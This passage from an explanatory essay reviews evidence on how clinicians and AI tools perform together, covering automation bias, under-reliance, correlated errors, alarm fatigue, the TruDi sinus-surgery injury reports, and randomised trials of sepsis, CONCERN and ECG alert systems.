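Their own counts point instead to under-reliance. Across the four failures, the clinicians started out right and the machine was wrong in 1,188 cases, and the clinicians gave up their right answer in only 169 of them. When the machine was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases. The clinicians overruled the machine often enough when it was wrong, but they were less accurate than the machine because they also overruled it when it was right.

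A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a similar result from a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. An AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but seeing its output did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave the output too little weight.

The trap may still exist where people have worked with a strong machine for years. But arithmetic explains much of the pattern in these data, because the better the machine is relative to the person, the smaller the share of disagreements in which the person is right. The machine was the better member in all four failures, and the clinicians were slightly better in all three successes.

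### What hundreds of experiments found

A much larger body of evidence shows the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.

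On average, teams beat unaided people by 0.64 but fell short of their better member by 0.23. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most life-or-death narrow tasks do, teams fell short of their better member by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they beat their better member by 0.19, but this could have been due to chance.

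Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In the other, people classified images of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but people who are better at the task would also be right more often when they disagreed with the AI, even if they were no better at judging when to trust it.

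Medicine seems to be no exception. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but full complementarity was less common than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one member handed the case to the other. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that the teams did not outperform "medical AI alone". The article reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA whose authors infer that doctors who check a superior AI will probably make its care worse. One of the four authors runs a medical AI company, and another has invested in it.

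Most of these experiments used older, specialised AI, so newer systems might have changed the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and the October run covered 420 papers. Teams beat unaided people by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 when eight outlying experiments were left out.

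Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The association was clearer in the 2026 analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The effect of AI explanations is less settled. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger improvements over the unaided person in the 2026 analysis.

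The clinical evidence on language models is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. In a trial with simulated patients, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, assisted physicians did not differ significantly from the AI alone. The estimate was so imprecise that the physicians' odds of success could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

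Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular team. But they show that nobody should assume a team will be more accurate than either member. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors improve on a program also has to test the program without them.

### Shared errors

A team has less to gain when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose a person gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and a machine gets 880. If the person is also wrong in every case the machine gets wrong, the team can be more accurate than the machine only by reaching answers that neither member had. If they have these same scores but never err on the same case, the person is right in all 120 cases that the machine gets wrong.

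Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study someone who doesn't know exactly how good the machine is. Their test is easier than complementarity, because the team only has to beat the person alone. In their basic model, let *γ* be the strongest overlap (covariance) between the two members' errors that the person considers possible, *δ* the weakest possible link between the machine's prediction and the truth, and *e* the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is due to error. There is a way of using the machine that is certain to help if and only if

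*γ* < *δe*.

If the person's and the machine's errors tend to go in opposite directions, *γ* is negative, and any machine whose output reliably tracks the truth will help. If their errors overlap, the machine must be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for the team to benefit. An expert whose errors resemble the machine's can therefore count on little improvement, even if the machine is fairly accurate.

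Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people with forecasts by GPT-5 models. Their errors were strongly correlated on questions about future events (0.96), but much less so on the results of social science experiments (0.22). When the models were told to disagree or to look for what others had missed, the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Forecasting is very different from reading scans, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine makes different errors from people just because it works differently.

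Even when people and a model make different errors, the team has to work out whose answer to use on each question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from science to detecting deception. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the right side could have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The best method for choosing between the answers, based on how confident each side was, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which may have been chance. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

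Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from questions the model answered correctly. On questions it got wrong, the gain was small and not significant. People had learned to accept good advice, but showed no clear sign of getting better at rejecting bad advice. Experts might do better, since their greater knowledge could help them catch errors.

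### Accuracy is not safety

All these comparisons count every error equally, as the formula for net extra deaths does. A team can therefore be both more accurate and more dangerous than either of its members.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients who come to a hospital need emergency treatment. The person recognises 80 of them and the machine 90, and each raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 900. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated. Campagner and colleagues describe two rules for combining their judgements. Under "diagnostic skepticism", the team treats a patient as an emergency only if both members flag the case, while under "diagnostic alertness" one flag is enough. In the last column, a missed emergency counts as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

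| | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 20 | 90 | 89.0% | 490 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 290 |
| Team, both must flag | 28 | 9 | 96.3% | 569 |
| Team, either may flag | 2 | 171 | 82.7% | 211 |

The team that needs two flags is by far the most accurate, because most patients are not emergencies and it rarely raises a false alarm, but it also does the most harm. The team that needs one flag is the safest of the four, although it is less accurate than either member.

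Which team is better depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. The stricter team misses 26 more emergencies but raises 162 fewer false alarms, so it is better only if a missed emergency is less than about 6.2 (162/26) times as bad as a false alarm. How much worse a missed emergency is depends partly on medical facts, since false alarms can lead to needless treatment and take staff away from other patients, and partly on a judgement about how much risk to accept.

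Ferrario and colleagues note that the definition of complementarity works with other measures of success as well as with error rates. If the measure is total harm, the team that needs one flag achieves complementarity and the other does not. But researchers would have to agree on the weights before the experiment, or they could choose the weights that made their team look best.

Even then, complementarity is only relative. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, two poor decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together. A team that is right 62% of the time has complementarity if its members are right 55% and 60% of the time alone, but no hospital should rely on it to diagnose sepsis. The gain may also take too much time or attention to be worthwhile.

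Studies of real teams seldom measure harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most reported benefits for teams. But the studies usually measured short-term task performance, such as diagnostic accuracy, rather than what happened to the patients.

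## Advice on a single case: diagnosis and surgery

Advice on a scan or a patient has no effect until a clinician acts on it, so the outcome depends on how clinicians respond to both right and wrong advice. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give professionals advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record their decisions.

### Four ways to misjudge advice

A radiologist advised by a program reports that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is normal when it shows a small tumour. Nobody can tell from the report alone what went wrong, because several effects can lead to the same mistake.

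| | What the radiologist saw | What the radiologist believed | What the radiologist did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A suspicious shadow that the program had not marked | The program would have marked a real tumour | Dismissed the shadow |
| Complacency | An unmarked scan, at a glance | The program hardly ever misses anything | Stopped looking early |
| Anchoring | The program's low risk score, then the shadow | The shadow looked fairly harmless | Rated the risk too low |
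| Under-reliance | The program's mark on the tumour | The mark was another false alarm | Overruled the program |

Anchoring is the hardest of these for radiologists to notice in themselves, because they sincerely regard the final rating as their independent judgement. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974, after showing that even an irrelevant number shifts people's later estimates towards it.

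The program in the first row misled the radiologist by marking nothing. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call this an omission error in *Stuck on Suggestions*. In a commission error, by contrast, a person accepts a false suggestion from the machine. Omission errors are harder to study because people also overlook tumours without a program.

A clinician can follow wrong advice without being biased. If a program is right nine times out of ten and the clinician has no particular reason to doubt it, deferring to it is sensible, even though this will sometimes lead to a mistake. Few experiments can distinguish these mistakes from automation bias, because most record people's answers but not their reasons.

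### How much accuracy wrong advice costs

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each scan, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

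| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings after right advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the journal publisher's account of the study. They resisted wrong advice better than the others but still got most of the scans wrong when the advice was wrong.

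Nobody in the experiment read the scans without advice, so the drop from about 80% to 20% does not show how many errors the advice caused. Radiologists might have found some of those 12 scans difficult anyway, but the direction of the errors suggests that the advice caused a good part of them. When the advice put a scan in too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias towards the suggestion, and the very experienced ones scored 1.2.

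In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with a program and once without, a comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. On scans where the program had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the program's errors. A false mark is also an easy error for an expert to catch, because it shows exactly where to look.

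*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a much larger experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

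The researchers rated participants' performance higher the more they worried about emergency patients and the less they worried about the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% loss seems to mean that participants were equally worried about both groups, and a larger loss that they were more worried about the non-emergency patients.

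According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every version of the display included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so the evidence against the bad predictions was always on the screen. It made little difference, and neither did the AI's notes, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

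Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm did poorly, but they got these same cases wrong once they saw its misleading prediction. Testing the two separately would have led people to expect each to make up for the other's weaknesses. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want organisations to test the person and the machine together before using such a tool, on cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly, and to report the results for each group of cases separately.

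Their own figures show why an average is not enough. Suppose each of a tool's predictions were either as good as the best in the experiment or as bad as the worst. The tool would still improve average performance as long as fewer than about a third were that bad. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore buy a tool that regularly made nurses overlook emergencies they would have recognised unaided. The three researchers developed a testing method of this kind, so they have a stake in the recommendation, and they concede that it is slow and expensive compared with testing an algorithm by itself. Most of their participants were undergraduates, and practising nurses may be harder to mislead.

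### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation is that people search less for evidence themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment that tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when using AI. The test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and ten readers is a small sample. But the experiment measured where people looked as well as what they answered, and they seem to have looked less at these cancers because the AI had not flagged them.

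People who examine the evidence carefully can still judge it differently after seeing the machine's answer, so reduced search cannot explain everything. Morey, Rayo and Woods think this happened to the nurses in their study. They do not attribute the nurses' mistakes to laziness or to a decision to defer to the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues measured such a shift directly. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, and again at least two weeks later with a program's estimates on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the program's 0.44, so the final answers tended to fall near the midpoint between the two.

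Splitting the difference is often sensible, because the average of two estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one if they are about equally reliable and their errors are unrelated. The program made the experts more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. This anchoring is still a problem because the experts also moved towards the program's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far.

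The errors matter most near certain cutoffs. One type of DNA test, for example, needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that has too few, the test can miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment. The experts' estimates improved on average with the program's help, but in 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with it. Of these changes, which could have affected a patient's treatment, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

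Those 38 judgements give the study an automation bias rate of 7%. An earlier review of clinical studies, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the program was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often experts gave up a right answer when the program was wrong. But it may also overstate the program's influence, because experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one without any advice, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

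The pathology experiment also bears on the FDA's concern that urgency makes automation bias worse. For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They gave up right answers as often with the time limit as without it, 19 times in 280. But when they did, their new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. The weight they gave the program's estimate was also higher under the limit, at 0.48 instead of 0.41. With so few cases, this is modest support for the FDA's view, though it is more relevant than a paper on aerospace.

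### When the machine gets worse

If wrong advice misleads people mainly by shaping their first impression, they should resist it better when they commit to an answer before seeing it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI whose accuracy fell during the experiment. The 48 participants, described as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but had set its answers to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten.

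Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% over the four blocks. They resisted the machine to some extent, since they were still right more than half the time when it was always wrong. But from the second block on, they did worse with the machine than people did without it. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, those who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start.

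In the group that first classified each recording alone, participants' accuracy before they received the advice stayed roughly constant throughout, but their confidence in those judgements fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent machine began to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine. This would differ from anchoring, because the person forms the right impression and then abandons it.

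Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so even when the researchers asked about changes in the system. This is partly understandable. If a physician is right 80% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the machine's, the two will disagree in about 26% of cases when the machine is right 90% of the time, and in 44% when it is right 60% of the time. Over ten recordings, nobody could be expected to notice the difference between roughly three disagreements and four. But when the machine is always wrong, they will disagree in eight cases out of ten, and most participants still did not report a problem.

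Real machines seldom fail this fast or this completely. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The mismatch may have confused people, but it was also present when they judged without the machine's help, so it is unlikely to explain the whole loss. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a machine whose reliability rose and fell.

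### The cost of checking

How easily people can check the advice may matter as much as how they think. Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when checking it takes little effort. If a program marks a spot on a scan, the doctor can quickly inspect it. If it gives a diagnosis for a complicated patient, the doctor may have to work through the case again to check it, and so gain little from the advice.

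Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits several results. In a randomised trial that he reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those with ordinary reference sources 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 had excellent advice but perhaps could not tell how good it was. The hypothesis would also explain why expert readers dismissed false marks on brain scans while breast-screening readers overlooked so many cancers that the AI had missed. To check that an unmarked scan is clear, a reader has to search the whole image, and the program was supposed to save that work.

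Wrong advice from people can mislead physicians too. Sánchez also describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing a colleague's second opinion with a program's may therefore not introduce a new weakness to a hospital, although the program will repeat its mistakes wherever it is used.

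### Rejecting good advice

The same clinicians can follow an AI's bad advice and reject its good advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in 21 short written cases. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

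On average, the participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than in the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They were told after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, so they could have learned that more than half were wrong, yet they accepted about two-thirds of all the recommendations. These numbers are rough because the participants came from a paid online panel that relied on self-reported professions, and because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

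Under-reliance may be the bigger problem where the program is very good. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looks for severe narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The program identified all 100 severe cases in a set of 200 heart ultrasounds, but five cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with its help than without it. They did refer patients for further investigation more appropriately when they had its help. A doctor who disagrees with the program and orders another test has not ignored it, and may have responded in the best way available. Staff of the software company co-wrote the study, and the company has an interest in showing that doctors should use its product's findings.

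Surveys suggest that dermatologists are wary too. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 25% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39% were not. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites another survey, in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a tissue sample if they thought a mole was harmless but the AI called it malignant. If they suspected cancer but the AI called the mole benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to take one.

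If dermatologists really behaved like this, they would be using the AI only to add suspicion, like the team that treats a patient as an emergency after a single flag. The program could cause unnecessary procedures, but it could not stop them from investigating a cancer they had spotted. It could still harm patients if dermatologists looked less carefully because of it. However, these are intentions stated in a questionnaire, and dermatologists may act differently when they have just seen a confident wrong answer on a screen.

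More experienced pathologists relied less on the program in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, as did more experienced radiologists in the mammography study. This protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to disregard good advice.

### From planted errors to deaths

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a machine may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is unusual because its design makes it possible to measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses on the screen in 140 of them and ran in the background in the other 120, where the doctors could not see its suggestions.

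The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 29 of these. In the unassisted consultations, the AI's suggestion was hidden from the doctor. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, leaving an excess of about eight that may reflect automation bias.

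That excess may be due to chance (P = 0.09). After statistical adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range from 3 points in the AI's favour to 37 points against it. But doctors with AI included the right diagnosis among their three allowed answers 75% of the time, compared with 62% for doctors without it. The gain came mainly from hard cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors with AI did about 8 points worse than those without, although that comparison was exploratory.

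So the trial neither establishes automation bias nor rules out a large amount of it. It does show that in an experiment with no unaided group, researchers can blame the machine for many errors that people would have made without it.

Experiments with planted errors have a further limitation. They measure how people respond when the machine is wrong, while a patient's risk also depends on how often it is wrong. Let *A* be people's accuracy after right advice, *B* their accuracy after wrong advice, *r* their accuracy without advice, and *e* the machine's error rate. With the machine, their accuracy is

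(1 − *e*)*A* + *eB*,

so the machine helps whenever

*e* < (*A* − *r*) / (*A* − *B*).

For the inexperienced radiologists, *A* was 79.7% and *B* was 19.8%, but nobody measured *r*. If they would have rated 70% of the scans correctly alone, the program would have helped them as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases. At 75%, the limit would be about 8%. The researchers made the program wrong in 30% of the main set, far more often than programs in clinical use are, so such a program could still be beneficial in the clinic despite alarming laboratory results.

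This calculation assumes that *B* stays the same when errors are rarer. It could be too optimistic, because people who meet an error in every third case have reason to become suspicious, while those who have seen hundreds of good answers in a row may be much easier to mislead. It could also be too pessimistic, because participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, and they usually lack the medical history, earlier scans and colleagues that might have alerted them to an error.

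Experiments with planted errors are good evidence that advice can replace right decisions with wrong ones, but they are not enough to estimate how many patients die as a result. In the formula for net extra deaths, they provide some information about *a*, the share of decisions that the machine turns from right to wrong, but none about *u*, the chance that later checks miss the error, or *h*, the chance that an uncaught error kills. A simple count of correct ratings also treats all errors alike, although placing a mammogram in too high a category usually leads to more tests, while placing it in too low a category can delay the treatment of a cancer.

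Trials with real patients capture the machine's actual error rate and the later checks. Their results in breast screening are encouraging. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

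The trial also counted cancers that came to light between screenings, because finding more cancers would be less impressive if the programme also missed more of the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI-supported group did no worse by the trial's standard. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and screening correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups.

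Some radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked a cancer because the AI did not mark it, but the AI helped them find more cancers than any they missed this way. The same holds for a trial of 685 people undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when a program pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer, and some of the additional findings might never have harmed anyone. Most trials that do measure deaths are about alarms.

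### Injuries in sinus surgery

In surgery, wrong advice can injure the patient within seconds. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The sinuses lie close to the brain and major arteries. In 2021 the system's seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software.

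*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a republished Reuters investigation, examined reports to the FDA about the device. In the device's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

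Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas. Ralph alleges that the system misdirected her surgeon during a 2022 operation. Fernihough, whose operation was in 2023, alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event occurred. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

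The company is right about the limits of such reports, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The reports are unconfirmed and often lack detail, several may describe the same incident, and the FDA warns against using them alone to assign blame. More importantly, nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, reports could have risen about tenfold with no change in the risk to each patient. Surgeons and hospitals may also have become more willing to report problems.

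It is also unclear what the AI contributed. Acclarent described a feature that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The fault could lie in the new software, in older parts of the system, in its setup, or in the surgery itself, which carries risks even without navigation. The same surgeon performed the operations in both lawsuits, so the two cases are not independent evidence.

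Even if the display was wrong, automation bias may not have played a part. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which supplies the brain. Reuters could not see those records. If the account is accurate, the surgeon may have had no sign that the display was wrong, and a more sceptical surgeon might have made the same mistake. If he did have other signs that the instrument was in the wrong place but followed the display anyway, the case would resemble the laboratory experiments.

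To settle the matter, investigators would need the system's own records of each operation, the number of operations with the old and new software, and measurements of how accurately each version locates an instrument. A trial before the launch could have supplied some of this evidence. But under FDA rules, most devices with AI can reach the market without tests on patients if the manufacturer can point to a similar device the agency has already authorised, even if that device contained no AI.

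## Alarms: hospital wards, emergency calls and nuclear warning

An alarm interrupts people who are busy with something else, unlike a program that a radiologist consults about a scan already on the screen. The alarm's designers therefore have to decide how strong the evidence must be before it goes off. Lowering the threshold, the score that triggers the alarm, catches more of the patients who are getting worse but also causes more false alarms.

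Suppose 1% of a hospital's 10,000 patients will deteriorate, and its alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The alarm flags 80 of the 100 patients who will deteriorate and 990 of the 9,900 who will not, so about one in 13 of its 1,070 alarms is true.

Published sepsis models differ widely in how they balance missed cases against false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes one model that caught 26% of cases and flagged 2% of patients without sepsis, and another that caught 90% and flagged 36%. Alarms with those error rates would produce the following results in the same imaginary hospital.

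| Alarm | Patients caught | Patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict (26% and 2%) | 26 | 74 | 198 |
| Medium (80% and 10%) | 80 | 20 | 990 |
| Sensitive (90% and 36%) | 90 | 10 | 3,564 |

The medium alarm catches 54 more patients than the strict one, with about 15 additional false alarms for each extra patient. The sensitive alarm catches only 10 more than the medium one, with about 257 additional false alarms for each. Lowering the threshold of a single model would not produce exactly these numbers, but the number of false alarms per extra patient usually rises in the same way, because the clearest cases set off the alarm first.

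If a nurse needs five minutes to check each false alarm, checking 257 takes about 21 hours. That time might be worth spending to save a life, provided the nurse does not take it from other patients who need it.

### Alarm fatigue

The table assumes that staff respond to every alarm. In practice, people who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms less often or more slowly, which is called alarm fatigue. Suppose nurses answer every strict alarm but only 30% of the medium ones, without knowing which are true. They would reach 26 deteriorating patients with the strict alarm and 24 with the medium one, even though the medium alarm detects three times as many.

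Alarm fatigue is a kind of under-reliance, and it is partly reasonable. When 12 alarms in 13 are false, a nurse who assumes the latest one is false will usually be right. But the true alarm looks like the others until somebody checks the patient.

Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the charity Sepsis Alliance, says in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* that some sepsis programs produce so many false alerts that staff switch them off without acknowledging them. Mirugwe (2026) reports in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023.

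Staff paid far more attention to TREWS, a sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in five hospitals over two years, and clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of them. Of the alerts they assessed, 38% concerned patients with confirmed sepsis. At the clinicians' request, the developers had made the program wait for a sign of organ trouble before sending an alert. The alert appears in a corner of the screen with a list of reasons, and staff can keep working without dismissing it.

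The higher share of true alarms probably explains part of the difference between 13% and 89%, but the hospitals, displays and training also differed. Delays also matter, because sepsis can kill within hours. Clinicians had assessed only 53% of the TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three.

### Trials that counted deaths

An encouraging randomised trial tested CONCERN, a program that measures how worried nurses are about a patient. Nurses often notice that a patient looks paler or seems slightly confused before the vital signs change, and they then check the patient more often and write more notes than the rules require. Other staff rarely look at these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. CONCERN looks for patterns in the timing, frequency and content of the nurses' records and uses them to show a green,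 yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The icon updates hourly, and the patient's nurses and doctors can see it.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Medicine in April 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to show the icon or to provide usual care without it. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. Deaths occurred in 0.55% of stays with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Clinician. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon. Patients in the CONCERN group were also about 25% more likely to need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which Rossetti and colleagues see as a sign that staff acted earlier.

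That explanation is plausible, but the way the trial counted deaths complicates it. The analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and later died there, the trial recorded a transfer and no death. If the icon led staff to move more dying patients to intensive care, the death count could therefore fall without anyone being saved. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop in deaths. The CONCERN group had about 133 fewer deaths than expected from the other group's rates, but only about 58 more transfers, so deaths would still be lower than expected if all the extra transferred patients had died.

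*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a program that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) and warns the physician when a patient has a high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The true relative reduction in risk could plausibly be from 1% to 30%. But deaths fell mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the other group, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible.

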